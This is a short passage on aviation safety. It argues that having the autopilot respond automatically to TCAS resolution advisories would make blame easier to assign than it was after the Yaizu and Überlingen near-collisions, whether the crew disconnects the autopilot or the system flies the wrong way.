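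Automatic responses to resolution advisories would make responsibility easier to assign than it was at Yaizu or Überlingen. The flight recorder can capture a crew's decision to disconnect the autopilot, and the FAA's statement about taking responsibility then describes something the crew did. If the crew leaves the autopilot connected and it flies the wrong way, investigators can start with the manufacturer, the airline's maintenance and the regulator that approved the design.
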